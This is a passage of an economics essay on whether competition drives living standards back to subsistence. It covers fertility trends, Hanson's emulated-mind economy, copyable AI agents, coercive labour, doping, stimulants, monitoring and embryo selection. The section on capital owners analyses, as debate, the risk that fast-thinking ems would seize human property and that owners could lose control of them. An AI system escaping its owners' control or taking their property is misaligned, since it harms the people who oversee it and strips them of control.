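Like income growth, population growth must eventually stop. A population of ten billion that doubled every century would outnumber the galaxy's atoms in about 20,000 years. Growth could stop because people choose smaller families or because they cannot afford more children, and physics does not determine which. Hanson needs his claim about fast-growing groups to rule out a stop by choice, and that claim is much less certain than his arithmetic.

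### Ways to avoid subsistence

Wei Dai's essay lists six ways people might stay above subsistence in the long run. Growth might never end, if we have misunderstood physics or the nature of value. Most of the other ways hold down population. A world government might limit births, or strong defences might let each nation limit its own births and keep out invaders and migrants. Ideas that spread from person to person might divert effort from raising children. Disease, war or natural disasters might also keep the population low.

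Disaster is the least attractive of these and would achieve little. With α at 1/3, a plague that killed a third of the population would raise the survivors' income by only about 14 percent, and the gain would disappear as the population recovered. The spread of ideas is more promising, but parents may resist them or pass on others that favour large families. Szabo similarly argued that culture in general might keep overcoming our genes but is itself subject to competition.

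In Wei Dai's remaining scenario, a nation that spends too much on raising people and too little on building machines may lose power to one with a better mix, so competition could favour small populations. Hanson told him to learn more about the theory of economic growth but did not explain what he thought was wrong with the idea. It seems sound where machines add more to a nation's strength than additional people do. This scenario would leave a surplus, though who received it would depend on who owned the machines.

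Hanson also replied that he was mainly predicting the median income, so nations with strong defences could stay rich while most of the world's people were poor. Wei Dai objected that the average matters too. If one person had half of the world's income and everyone else lived at subsistence, that person could still preserve a lot of nature. Wei Dai's argument is stronger on the question of spare resources, because a poor majority does not prevent a rich minority from keeping things that bring no competitive advantage.

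In *Good News About Subsistence* (2009), Caplan describes how an ordinary family might join such a minority. He advises parents who worry about crowding to have fewer children and put the money they save into a trust holding land or other assets that gain value as population grows. This advice is consistent with the Malthusian model. If α is 1/3 and resource owners are paid the value of what their resources add to output, doubling the population lowers wages by 21 percent but raises the rent on each acre by 59 percent. The family's descendants would become a smaller share of the population but need not decline in number.

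However, they would depend on a growing majority of poorer people to respect their property. The trust is therefore no substitute for coordination, because even if it provided enough resources, they would still have to enforce their claim to those resources.

Caplan also doubts that subsistence would be as grim as it sounds. Even if raising two children took nearly all of an average income, people might still have superb virtual entertainment, because it would have become so cheap relative to children. Anyone who chose to have one fewer child could afford much more. Like Devereaux's pottery, such pleasures survive because they use few resources. That would not protect values that take up much of a parent's time or land.

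### When technology adds to spare resources

Once resources can also grow, at a rate *g*ₓ, income per head changes at *g*ᴀ + α*g*ₓ − α*n*. Technology therefore adds to spare resources per head when:

*g*ᴀ/α + *g*ₓ > *n*

Technology uses up spare resources when the inequality is reversed. Better methods raise *g*ᴀ and new sources of energy or land raise *g*ₓ, but technology can also raise population growth, *n*, by keeping more children alive or by making workers who can be copied. If α is 1/3, an invention that adds one percentage point to population growth must also add a third of a point to the growth of technology, or an equivalent amount of new resources, to leave the growth of income per head unchanged.

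For now the inequality favours abundance. Devereaux expects world population to peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, and when *n* is zero or below, any improvement in technology makes people richer on average. The danger is that progress slows while population growth recovers, or that population growth rises faster than progress can.

How long a surplus lasts after the inequality reverses depends on how fast the population grows. If average income is twenty times subsistence and technology and resources stop growing, the population must multiply 8,000-fold, or double about thirteen times, before everyone is at subsistence. At 1 percent growth a year, this would take people about 900 years. It would take copyable workers thirteen weeks if their number doubled every week, each needed as much to live on as a person, and someone could supply the hardware that quickly.

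## Slow human reproduction and workers that can be copied

A pregnancy lasts nine months, and parents spend about eighteen years raising the child. Alexander counts this among the physical limits on competition, because it holds back even a sect that wants as many children as possible. If every couple in a sect had ten children, and all of them survived and stayed, the sect would grow fivefold in a 25-year generation, or 6 to 7 percent a year. In the Malthusian model, with α at 1/3, technology that improves by a little over 2 percent a year would keep even this population from getting poorer.

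### World fertility in 2026

In most of the world, though, birth rates are falling. The average woman had about five children in 1950 and has a little more than two today, according to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026). Two-thirds of people live in countries where the average is below two.

A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to replace itself, because some children die before they can have children. This replacement rate is about 2.1 in rich countries and about 2.20 for the world. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argued in August 2026 that humanity had probably fallen below it for the first time. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, the UN's figure for 2026 is 2.23 births per woman, but the two economists think it misses recent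 declines in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines. They put the figure at 2.19 at most, and concede that this is too close to 2.20 to settle which year the world fell below replacement.

The decline in fertility is much clearer than the date when the global rate falls below replacement. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that 37 countries recently recorded 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. Very low fertility has also spread beyond rich countries. In 2025 the rate was 0.87 births per woman in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.51 in Mexico. Africa, at 4.0, is the only region still above replacement, and Pew Research Center reports that the UN expects the rate there to fall to 2.0 by 2100.

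World population will keep growing for a while because the large generations of recent decades are still having children. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to peak at about nine billion around 2056, while the UN's main projection puts the peak at 10.29 billion in 2084.

Nobody has a well-supported explanation for the decline in fertility. The summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) describes two economists' statistical model of 236 countries since 1950, in which 219 national trends point down and none is levelling off. They found that no common explanation fits this pattern, and they conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

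### Whether low fertility will last

Geruso and Spears think it probably will. They look at how many children women have had by the end of their childbearing years, since annual birth rates can fall and recover when people change the timing of births. Wherever this lifetime number has become low, it has not risen again. Government payments to parents can raise births in a given year without changing the lifetime number much.

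Hanson's forecast of a return to subsistence depends on groups that keep having large families eventually outnumbering everyone else. They will do so only if enough of their children stay. If each couple has *c* surviving children and a fraction *r* of them remain in the group, its size changes by a factor of *cr*/2 per generation. With ten surviving children per couple, the group stays the same size if 20 percent remain and doubles if 40 percent do.

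A reader of Alexander's essay applied this calculation to Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as possible. He assumed that 80 percent of each generation leave, which would prevent the population explosion the movement hopes for. The Amish of North America, by contrast, have large families, and most of their children stay in the community. Their population has doubled about every twenty years for decades.

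Children who leave the group still count towards the world's population. Suppose everyone outside the group, including those who left it, has 1.6 children per couple, so that without newcomers their numbers would shrink by a fifth per generation. If each generation the group multiplies by *R* and loses *L* children per member, the number of outsiders per member settles at *L*/(*R* − 0.8), provided *R* is more than 0.8. The table gives the group's eventual share for three cases.

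| Children per couple | Share who stay | Group's growth per generation | Group's eventual share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | none | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 2-fold | 29% |
| 6 | 85% | 2.55-fold | 80% |

In the middle case, the group never becomes a majority, but the children who leave it keep adding to the rest of the population, which eventually doubles every generation too. If the group starts as one person in a thousand, world population shrinks for five generations, to 44 percent of its starting size, then recovers and passes that size in the eighth generation. So Geruso and Spears could be right about the next century and Hanson about the centuries after it. The lack of a rebound so far is little evidence about which groups will eventually dominate, because a group that small has almost no effect on national averages.

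### How children inherit family size

The calculation assumes that each generation of the group wants as many children as the last. In the general population, family size passes only weakly from parents to children. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds that people have about 4 percent more children for each additional sibling they grew up with. If that held for very large families, someone from a family of ten children would have about a third more children than someone from a family of two. That might mean 2.7 children instead of two, still far fewer than ten.

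The link may also be weakening in some places. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France, after adjusting for social and economic differences, the link was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born about 35 years earlier. Most earlier studies of developed countries found that the link had stayed stable or grown stronger.

The average link between parents' and children's family sizes can be weak even if a few groups pass on large families almost intact. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by Kolk and colleagues in which 80 percent of people start with an inherited preference for small families, and anyone may copy the small families they see around them. Low fertility spreads at first. But if children inherit their parents' preferences faithfully enough, people who want large families always come to dominate.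 Low fertility lasts only if society keeps inventing new ways of life that draw people towards small families.

Each such invention lowers *r* in the retention sum. A sect that has learned to keep its children away from television may lose them to something else thirty years later. Slow reproduction helps because it gives the rest of society decades to win over each new generation.

### Hanson's emulation economy

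Copying workers removes both the delay of raising children and the problem of children who leave. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines that engineers can scan a human brain and build a computer model that responds as the original would. He calls the model an em, short for emulation. A copy of an em starts as an adult with the original's skills, memories and loyalties. It may change its mind later, but no one has to persuade it at the start, as parents must persuade a child.

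An em needs hardware, electricity, cooling and space. Suppose these cost $1 an hour, and an em's work sells for $20. Anyone who can run another copy then gains $19 an hour. As more copies offer the same work, its price falls, but adding another copy remains profitable until the price reaches $1. At that point the wage equals the running cost, which is subsistence for a machine worker. If hardware becomes cheaper, the wage can fall further.

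An owner who refuses to make copies can keep the wage at $20 only if all the other owners refuse too. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work, so if those thousand agreed to have their brains scanned, billions of refusals by other people would make little difference. A human doing the same work would also earn $1 an hour, however much she needs for food and rent.

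The growth condition for the Malthusian model shows why it would be hard for invention to keep wages up. If the number of workers doubles every year, it grows at a continuous rate of 69 percent. With α at 1/3 and fixed resources, technology must grow at a third of that rate, about 23 percent a year, to hold income steady. That is about 85 times the rate that would have kept German wages level in the nineteenth century. Hanson's economy doubles every month, mostly because the number of ems grows. If the number of ems also doubled every month, technology would have to become sixteen times better each year to hold income steady.

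These figures depend heavily on α, which measures how much crowding lowers income. Ems need little land, and owners could build more of the hardware they run on, so α might be small for them. If it were only 0.05, technology would need to grow at about 3.5 percent a year to keep up with a population that doubled every year. Even then, fast enough copying would lower wages, and owners would have a reason to keep copying as long as a worker earned more than it cost to run.

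Hanson describes the typical em as poor but not miserable. It can barely afford to exist, and it spends half or more of its waking hours working, but it loves its job and lives in a beautiful virtual world without hunger or illness. When it can no longer compete, it can retire to a much slower speed, which costs less. Because a typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a person, the whole era might last only a year or two in human time but would feel like thousands of years to its inhabitants.

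Bryan Caplan thinks Hanson greatly overstates how fast an em economy could grow. Hanson argues partly from a 3D printer that can make half of its own parts in three days, which suggests to him that factories could double in weeks or months. In his review on Econlib, Caplan answers that hundreds of bottlenecks would get in the way, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources. He adds that if ems were bad at even one crucial task, the economy would have to wait for humans to do it. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world economy's growth rate.

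If Caplan is right about the bottlenecks, people would have much more time to respond. The thirteen doublings that cut income from $20 an hour to $1 would take thirteen months at Hanson's pace, but almost a century if the number of workers doubled every seven and a half years. Wages would still end up at the same level unless a bottleneck permanently stopped the copying.

### Bostrom's drudgery and the empty Disneyland

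Nick Bostrom is more pessimistic because he doubts that anything like a human life would survive the competition. In a 2004 essay, he suggests that art and play were useful to our ancestors because they showed off qualities that others could not check directly. A copied mind that employers could inspect would gain nothing from such displays, and repetitive work might be the only kind that paid.

The pressure grows as wages fall. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and spends a tenth of its time on music. When its work sells for $20 an hour, it brings in an average of $18 an hour, so its owner might tolerate the music. When its work sells for $1 an hour, it brings in 90 cents and loses 10 cents every hour. Unless someone subsidises it, its owner will replace it with a copy that has no interest in music.

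Bostrom also considers the possibility that minds will no longer need to be complete. An owner could buy separate specialised programs for planning and arithmetic, then delete the parts of a mind that those programs make unnecessary, which might include consciousness. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the phrase "a Disneyland with no children" to describe a society that has astonishing technology but nobody who can experience it.

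Alexander responded in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He is fairly sure that fierce competition between minds that can edit themselves and one another would remove love, family, art and hobbies, because none of them is the most productive use of a mind's time. His one faint hope is that economic activity might produce patterns that reproduce, evolve and eventually think, while the workers carrying out that activity know nothing about them. Simple rules can produce complicated patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours, and some of those patterns can copy themselves.

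Alexander himself says that the second half of the post should have been a science fiction story. Even if such minds appeared, they would not preserve anything from ours. He hopes that value might arise again after competition has destroyed it, but that is no reason to expect any of the values people have now to survive competition.

Hanson and Alexander disagree mainly about how far an emulated mind, or em, can be edited. Hanson's ems keep recognisably human minds, so their owners have to accept human needs. Ems take breaks because tired workers make mistakes, and they befriend teammates because friendship makes the team's work more consistent. Alexander assumes that editing can remove the need for rest or friendship without affecting an em's skills. One commenter on Caplan's review suggested keeping an em's intellect and deleting its self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a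 part of the brain that could be removed this way without damaging the rest. That is true today, but the commenter doubted that anyone could emulate a whole brain without first learning far more about how its parts work.

Selection could have much the same effect without any editing. Owners who need only a thousand people out of eight billion can choose about one in eight million. Caplan asks why they wouldn't pick the most robot-like, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He finds this reassuring because such ems would never rebel. But for anyone who hopes that copied workers will have full lives, it comes closer to confirming Bostrom's fear.

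Caplan also doubts Hanson's prediction that owners would treat ems gently. Hanson argues that employers rarely inflict pain today, which suggests that it does not motivate skilled workers well. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if an employer hurt them. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and fear of execution seems to have made them work hard. An em that cannot leave its owner's computer is more like those scientists than like a free worker. Hanson's evidence comes from workers who can resign, so it supports his prediction only if ems can resign too.

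### Whether people who own capital stay rich

Falling wages need not make humans poor if they own the things that copied workers use. Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on their investments, far from the crowded em cities. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan says he nearly agrees with Hanson. He expects intelligent machines to vastly outnumber people and earn only their subsistence, while people own land, capital and huge numbers of robots. He summarizes this as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who argued that human ingenuity makes resources more plentiful over time.

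In the Malthusian model, thirteen doublings of the workforce cut wages to a twentieth of their original level and raise total output 400-fold. If resource owners receive the value of what their resources add to output, their income also rises 400-fold. A family with land or shares could become enormously rich while a family that owned nothing lost 95 percent of its wages.

So the prediction that people as a group stay rich may be correct and still be little comfort to someone without property. It also leaves out the ems. Hanson and Caplan expect the same wages, but Hanson says that most of our descendants will be poor because he counts ems among them, while Caplan says that our descendants will be rich because he counts only biological humans. Ems cannot be poor if they have no experiences, which Caplan thinks possible, but if they do have experiences, nearly everyone in Hanson's future lives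 at subsistence.

Caplan's more serious objection is that the owners may not keep their property. Hanson hopes that ems will respect human wealth because ems and humans will rely on the same laws and financial systems, and because robbing one group of retirees would endanger the others. Caplan replies that ems live so quickly that many generations pass in one human year. If each generation has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, he puts the chance of a seizure in any human year at around 40 percent.

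That figure requires about a hundred em generations a year. Ems running at a thousand times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, would go through only forty, and the yearly risk would be about 18 percent. The correction changes little, since a seizure would still be more likely than not within four years. The result depends much more on the 0.5 percent risk per generation, which Caplan offers only as an illustration. He does not expect a revolt, because he thinks owners would select ems for docility.

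Owners could still lose control of docile workers. When another commenter asked why people would not simply control the ems from the start, Hanson told him to consider how much control shareholders have over large companies today. Shareholders can own a firm for decades while its managers make nearly every decision, because courts stop the managers from taking the profits. Human owners in an em economy would need something like those courts, able to act quickly enough to restrain ems who think a thousand times faster than they do.

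### AI agents as copyable workers

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can already be copied, which is the feature of ems that matters most for wages. After training a model once, a developer can start another copy by loading the same files onto another machine. The copy is immediately as skilled as the original, without the childhood and schooling a human worker needs. As with ems, the number of copies depends on the supply of chips and electricity.

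But agents don't earn wages or decide to be copied. Customers pay a developer, or run a model on their own machines, and start another agent whenever they expect its work to be worth more than it costs. Applied to agents, Hanson's model therefore predicts prices instead of wages. Competition should push the price of an hour of an agent's work down towards the cost of running it, and this will happen fastest where many sellers offer equally good agents. A developer whose agents are clearly better can charge more and keep the difference.

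How agents affect human wages depends on how much of a job they can do. Suppose a job takes ten hours, and agents can do nine of those hours of work for almost nothing, but a person must do the tenth. A worker who used to finish one job in ten hours can now finish ten in the same time, so each hour of her work may become more valuable if there is enough demand for the extra work. Once agents can do the tenth hour as well, her wage for it falls towards the cost of running the agents, as in Hanson's model.

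Bostrom's fear also applies differently to agents. An em begins as a copy of someone who had friends and perhaps played music, and competition could take these away. Developers build agents for work from the start, and nobody knows whether agents have experiences or anything of their own to lose.

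## The limits of human bodies and minds

As long as employers need human workers, they have to accept that people get hungry, tired and ill. Alexander thinks this limits how cruel competition can make an employer. He imagines a slave-owner who tries to save money by cutting his slaves' food and sleep. Their output falls, and no amount of whipping restores it. He eventually finds that they get the most done when they are well fed and rested and have some time to relax. Rival plantations discover the same thing, so competition doesn't push the owners to be as cruel as they could be.

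Suppose that cutting a slave's food from 3,000 to 2,700 calories a day saves the owner $5 a year and costs him $3 in lost work. The owner makes the cut. A further cut to 2,400 calories would save another $5 but cost $12, so he stops at 2,700. The slave's hunger matters to the owner only because it slows the work. Nothing protects what the slave could lose without working less, such as his marriage.

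### Coercion and skilled work

An owner also has to know how hard his slaves are working. He can weigh the cotton each one picks, but he can't easily tell whether a slave who runs a shop has bargained for the best price. Alexander cites John Moes, a historian of slavery, who argued that ancient owners often solved this problem with rewards. An owner might let a slave choose his own trade and split the profits with him, or set a price at which he could buy his freedom. Suppose an enslaved shopkeeper earns $50 a month if he keeps nothing, just enough to avoid punishment, but $120 if he can keep a third. Letting him keep a third then raises the owner's share from $50 to $80.

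Moes thought that the whips and chains of the American South were a historical exception and probably inefficient. On his account, some Southerners tried letting slaves go into business and earn their freedom, and it paid well, but racist officials suppressed the attempts.

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, relates the choice between punishment and reward to whether a job mainly takes effort or mainly takes care. An overseer at a mine can see at once when a man stops digging, but a frightened or resentful goldsmith could waste gold for weeks before anyone noticed. Fenoaltea uses this distinction to explain how owners governed their slaves, and when they freed them, in mines, workshops, farms and households in antiquity and the Americas. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reach a related conclusion with a model of forced labour, in which coercion is more viable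 in industries where workers need not make investments that pay off only with their present employer, such as learning that employer's methods.

Coercion could still be very profitable. Wahl reports in *Slavery in the United States* that the country's nearly 4 million slaves had a market value of close to $4 billion just before the Civil War, and that their owners earned about the same rate of return as on other assets. The return was no higher because buyers bid up the price of a slave until it reflected everything they expected to take from him. At a return of 8 percent, the average price of about $1,000 implies that an owner took $80 a year from each slave beyond the cost of his keep.

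Moes could still be right that owners would have earned more by offering rewards. But the body's limits made only some kinds of cruelty unprofitable, while slavery itself remained profitable and took a war to end.

### Working hours in munitions factories

Detailed measurements of how exhaustion limits output come from Britain in the First World War. The government suspended its rules on working hours in munitions plants, and men there commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. A committee on the workers' health sent investigators to find out how much the long hours achieved. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalysed their records.

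His main data are 122 weekly observations, mostly from 1916, on four groups in a large factory in the Midlands. About 100 women shaped the metal bodies of fuzes, 40 women cut screw threads, 56 men did heavier work on fuze bodies, and 15 youths bored caps. A group's average working week ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours. Most of the workers earned piece rates, so the factory had recorded their output precisely, and they did not know anyone would study it. A wartime law also banned the informal limits on output that workers had previously kept to. Those limits could have hidden the effect of fatigue.

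Pencavel fitted one curve to weeks below 49 hours and another to longer weeks, joined at 49 hours. Below 49 hours, output rose in proportion to hours. Above that, each extra hour added less, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced about as much in 56 hours as in 70. For the same total hours, output was about 10 percent lower when they worked on Sunday and had no day of rest. By these estimates, six eight-hour days (48 hours) produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days (70 hours).

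The flattening is more certain than the exact peak. Simpler curves put the peak at 64 or 67 hours, and few of the observed weeks were that long. Hours varied with military demand, sickness and supplies of material rather than at random. Pencavel points out that workers who fell ill dropped out of the figures, so long hours may have done more damage than he measured. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, adds that a long week can harm the next week's work by leaving too little time to recover.

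The threshold also varies with the job. In separate records of 43 women who cut the ends off shell forgings, output rose in proportion to hours throughout, but most of these women worked 45 hours a week or less. soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* describes a modern call-centre study that found no threshold either. When agents worked 1 percent longer in a day, they handled about 0.9 percent more calls. The study compared longer and shorter days, so it doesn't show what happens when someone works 65 hours a week.

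Employers may have demanded the longest weeks, even though these achieved so little, because a physical limit restrains only those who know where it is. In 1893 William Mather cut the week at his Salford Iron Works from 53 hours to 48 and judged the result a success, but most private employers found reasons to doubt him. Piece rates may also have hidden the waste, since a factory that paid by the shell spent little on wages in hours when tired workers made few shells. The wartime committee knew of no employer who had tried shorter hours and wanted to return to longer ones. The body's limits meant that employers lost little by shortening the week, but the 48-hour week became normal only around 1919, and it took coordination through laws in most of western Europe and collective agreements in Britain.

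Technology also changed the work. The women who cut shells had clamped each one in place by jerking violently on a crowbar. New machines had a clamp that closed easily and a cutting tool that did not need constant guidance. This spared the workers' bodies and raised a physical limit on production. Pencavel estimates that output per hour was about 18 percent higher with the new machines.

Alexander expects the opposite. He suggests that Soylent, a drink that replaces meals, and modafinil, a drug against sleepiness, would let the slave-owner economise on food and sleep. The owner could also catch runaways with satellite tracking and use Valium to calm slaves too stressed to work, though none of these technologies would be good for the slaves.

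### Doping as a game

Sport gives a simple way to tell harmful from helpful enhancement. Two equally good runners compete for a prize of $100,000. If both or neither take a drug, each wins half the time. If only one takes it, he wins 80 percent of the time. The drug damages the health of any runner who takes it, and each would pay $10,000 to avoid the damage. The table shows one runner's average winnings, minus that cost if he takes the drug.

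| | Rival is clean | Rival dopes |
|---|---|---|
| Runner is clean | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Runner dopes | $70,000 | $40,000 |

Doping is worth an extra $20,000 whatever the rival does, so both dope, and each ends up with $40,000 instead of $50,000. Neither wins more often, and both have damaged their health. The extra speed was a positional advantage, a benefit that comes only from being ahead of others and so disappears when they catch up.

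Other enhancements may bring benefits that remain when everyone has them. Let *a* be the positional advantage from using one, *b* the benefit that remains, and *c* the cost to the user. A competitor gains by using it if *a* + *b* is greater than *c*. Everyone would be better off if nobody used it only if *c* is greater than *b*. The enhancement therefore creates a trap when:

*b* < *c* < *a* + *b*

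For the runners, *a* is $30,000, *b* is zero and *c* is $10,000. A drug that did $40,000 of damage would tempt neither of them. If chemists reduced the damage to $10,000, the runners would face a trap. If chemists then made the drug harmless, the trap would disappear, because both runners would take the drug and neither would lose anything. Making an enhancement safer can therefore create a trap or remove one.

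Testing changes athletes' choices as a fine changes the fish farmers' choices. If a test catches one doper in ten, the penalty must exceed $200,000 to outweigh the $20,000 gain. If it catches half of them, anything above $40,000 is enough. A drug that is detected in only one test in fifty would require a penalty of more than $1 million. Chemistry can therefore strengthen or weaken this restraint, depending on whether the testers or the dopers improve their methods faster.

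### Stimulants

*The impact of neuroscience on society* notes that sports competitions ban modafinil, methylphenidate and amphetamine as doping. Doctors prescribe them for conditions such as narcolepsy and ADHD, but healthy people also take them to study or work. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* reports widespread and growing use by students, lecturers and other professionals. Competition may be part of the reason. *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement* describes a survey at several universities in the United Arab Emirates in which medical students were the most overrepresented group among users.

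In controlled trials, drugs taken to improve thinking have brought only small benefits to people who have slept. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and Sumnall, 2020) combined the results of 47 studies. Methylphenidate improved overall performance by 0.21 standard deviations, enough for the average person on the drug to outscore about 58 percent of people on a placebo. Its largest reported gain was in recall, at 0.43. Modafinil improved overall performance by 0.12, and amphetamine had no detectable effect. Roberts and colleagues warn that the experiments do not accurately reflect how people use the drugs outside the laboratory.

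Alexander's slave-owner would care more about whether a drug could replace sleep. Repantis (2010) found that modafinil did more than a placebo to help sleep-deprived people stay awake, remember and plan. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, a later meta-analysis, found only limited potential for the drug in people who were not sleep-deprived. But according to *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*, repeated doses did not stop people's performance from getting worse over a long period without sleep.

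Most of these trials used simple tests of memory or attention. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a task closer to difficult everyday decisions. Participants saw a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable combination it could carry. Picking the items with the highest value for their weight often gives a poor result, because they may leave space that no other item fits. The number of possible combinations soon becomes too large to check one by one.

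Forty people aged 18 to 35 took part in four sessions at least a week apart. In each session, they received 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. They then tried eight knapsack problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt.

Participants found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. The average value of their knapsacks was slightly lower on the drugs, even though they worked harder. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved items in or out of the knapsack about six more times. Each move added less value under all three drugs. The first full knapsack they tried also had less in common with the best one, which led Bowman and colleagues to conclude that the drugs made the search less systematic.

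People whose moves were most productive on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while the least productive rose above it. Luck could explain extreme scores moving back towards the average, but not past it. Still, only 40 people were tested, on single doses, and people who take stimulants regularly may respond differently.

The knapsack experiment gives little reason to think that *b* in the doping game is large for rested people doing complicated work. The extra persistence might help with dull tasks. A student who revises for three more hours may do better in an exam even if she learns less per hour. If the examiners grade on a curve, much of her gain is positional.

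A mistaken belief about *a* can also drive a race. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, which draws lessons from chess, finds a stark gap between the expected and actual effects of these drugs. In the trial reported in *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, the drug improved participants' sense of wellbeing but not their thinking, which could make it seem more effective than it is. If students think their rivals gain from a drug, they may take it to keep up, even if it gives nobody an edge. Publishing the results of good trials could weaken such a race without a ban.

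### Electronic monitoring

Alexander mentions satellite tracking as a way to catch runaways, but electronic monitoring also makes ordinary supervision cheaper. Employers can record keystrokes, calls, routes and sales without paying someone to watch. If Fenoaltea is right that the cost of supervision limits coercion, cheaper supervision should let employers rely more on pressure and less on rewards.

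On average, though, monitoring does not seem to raise output. A 2022 meta-analysis of 70 samples by Siegel, König and Lazar found that electronic monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance, 0.11 with stress and −0.10 with job satisfaction. These relationships are weak, but they suggest that monitoring makes work slightly more stressful and less satisfying without generally improving performance. Another 2022 meta-analysis, by Ravid and colleagues, also found more stress and no improvement in performance. Workers thought better of monitoring when it was less invasive and their employer was open about it.

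Monitoring works in some cases, though this is not visible in the average. Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and productivity rose, mostly because the existing staff changed their behaviour. A stolen meal is easy to define, and a computer can spot the pattern in the sales records. The care that a nurse or an engineer takes is much harder to measure, and an employee judged by keystrokes can simply type more. Software would weaken this limit far more if it could judge the quality of a diagnosis or a design instead of only counting what people do.

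Restaurants still save money by preventing theft when all of them do it, so the gain is not purely positional. In the doping game, the runner who gains from the drug also suffers the damage to his health, whereas with monitoring the employer makes the choice and gains from it while the worker bears the stress. An employer may therefore monitor even when *c* is greater than *a* + *b*, unless workers can demand higher pay for it or leave.

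Cheaper measurement can also give workers more freedom. The ancient owner who split the profits with his slave needed to know what the slave had earned, but not how he spent his day. Similarly, an employer who can measure results accurately could pay for them instead of supervising hours.

### Embryo selection

Drugs and monitoring work on people who already exist. Parents who conceive by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can also test several embryos and choose which to implant. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or intelligence. If the score explains a fraction *R*² of the differences in IQ between people, choosing the highest-scoring of *n* embryos raises the child's expected IQ by:

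gain = *i*(*n*) × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *i*(*n*) is how far the best of *n* random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. *i*(*n*) is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The formula halves *R*² because siblings' scores vary only about half as much as those of unrelated people. The table gives the gain in IQ points over choosing at random.

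| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.3 |

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) estimated that the top-scoring embryo would average about 2.5 IQ points, or 2.5 centimetres in height, above the mean. Polygenic scores have improved since then, but doubling the number of embryos from five to ten still adds only about a third to the gain.

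The real gain could be smaller than the formula implies. Part of a score's success in predicting intelligence comes from differences between families, which do not help parents choose between sibling embryos. For example, educated parents pass on their genes and also provide books. Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' mostly European participants. Some embryos fail to implant, so the parents may have to use their second or third choice.

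Even if the average is accurate, a couple can predict little from it about their own child. Siblings' IQs differ so much that with an average gain of 2.8 points, the selected child would outscore a randomly chosen sibling only about 57 percent of the time.

Even so, in 2025 two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, were publicly offering IQ predictions for embryos, at reported prices of about $6,000 and up to $50,000. Parents must also pay for IVF, and the woman must undergo hormone treatment and surgery to collect her eggs.

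Whether this creates a trap depends on the trait. A lower risk of heart disease is just as valuable when everyone else's risk has fallen too, so *b* is large. Height is mostly a positional advantage. If every couple added 2.5 centimetres, nobody would stand out. Intelligence has both kinds of value. It helps one applicant take a university place from another, but it also helps people make discoveries that benefit everyone. Parents who already need IVF for other reasons have a low *c*. It is much higher for a couple who could conceive without IVF but use it because they fear their child would otherwise fall behind.

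Any such race would be slow, because each round of selection takes a human generation. If a tenth of parents gained three points for their children, the generation's average would rise by only 0.3 points. Parents and legislators would have decades to see the results before most families had taken part.

### Traits that constraints make useful

These technologies leave people recognisably human. Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* is about what could happen once technology removes deeper limits. He points to traits that anthropologists find in every culture, among them music, jokes, hospitality, mourning and gossip. Their form changes, as when people watch a story on television instead of hearing it by a fire, but the traits themselves have survived. He thinks they survive because our bodies, minds and surroundings keep us within a narrow range of possible ways to live. His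 argument has five steps:

1. Human traits evolved to suit particular constraints, and they last only while those constraints keep them useful.
2. Technology removes constraints.
3. When a constraint goes, somebody will give up a trait that has become unnecessary.
4. Whoever does so will have an advantage over those who keep it.
5. With enough time, beings without the trait will therefore replace those who have it, unless something controls the process.

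He uses Spiegelman's shrinking RNA as a model for the last two steps. He lists the constraints roughly in order of how serious their loss would be. One of the milder constraints is that our minds are separate. If people could connect their brains and share their memories, large groups might merge and work together better than any set of individuals. Another is that we cannot rewrite our own desires. If we could, someone who had a bad day might make herself a little happier, then find permanent bliss less disturbing, and adjust herself again.

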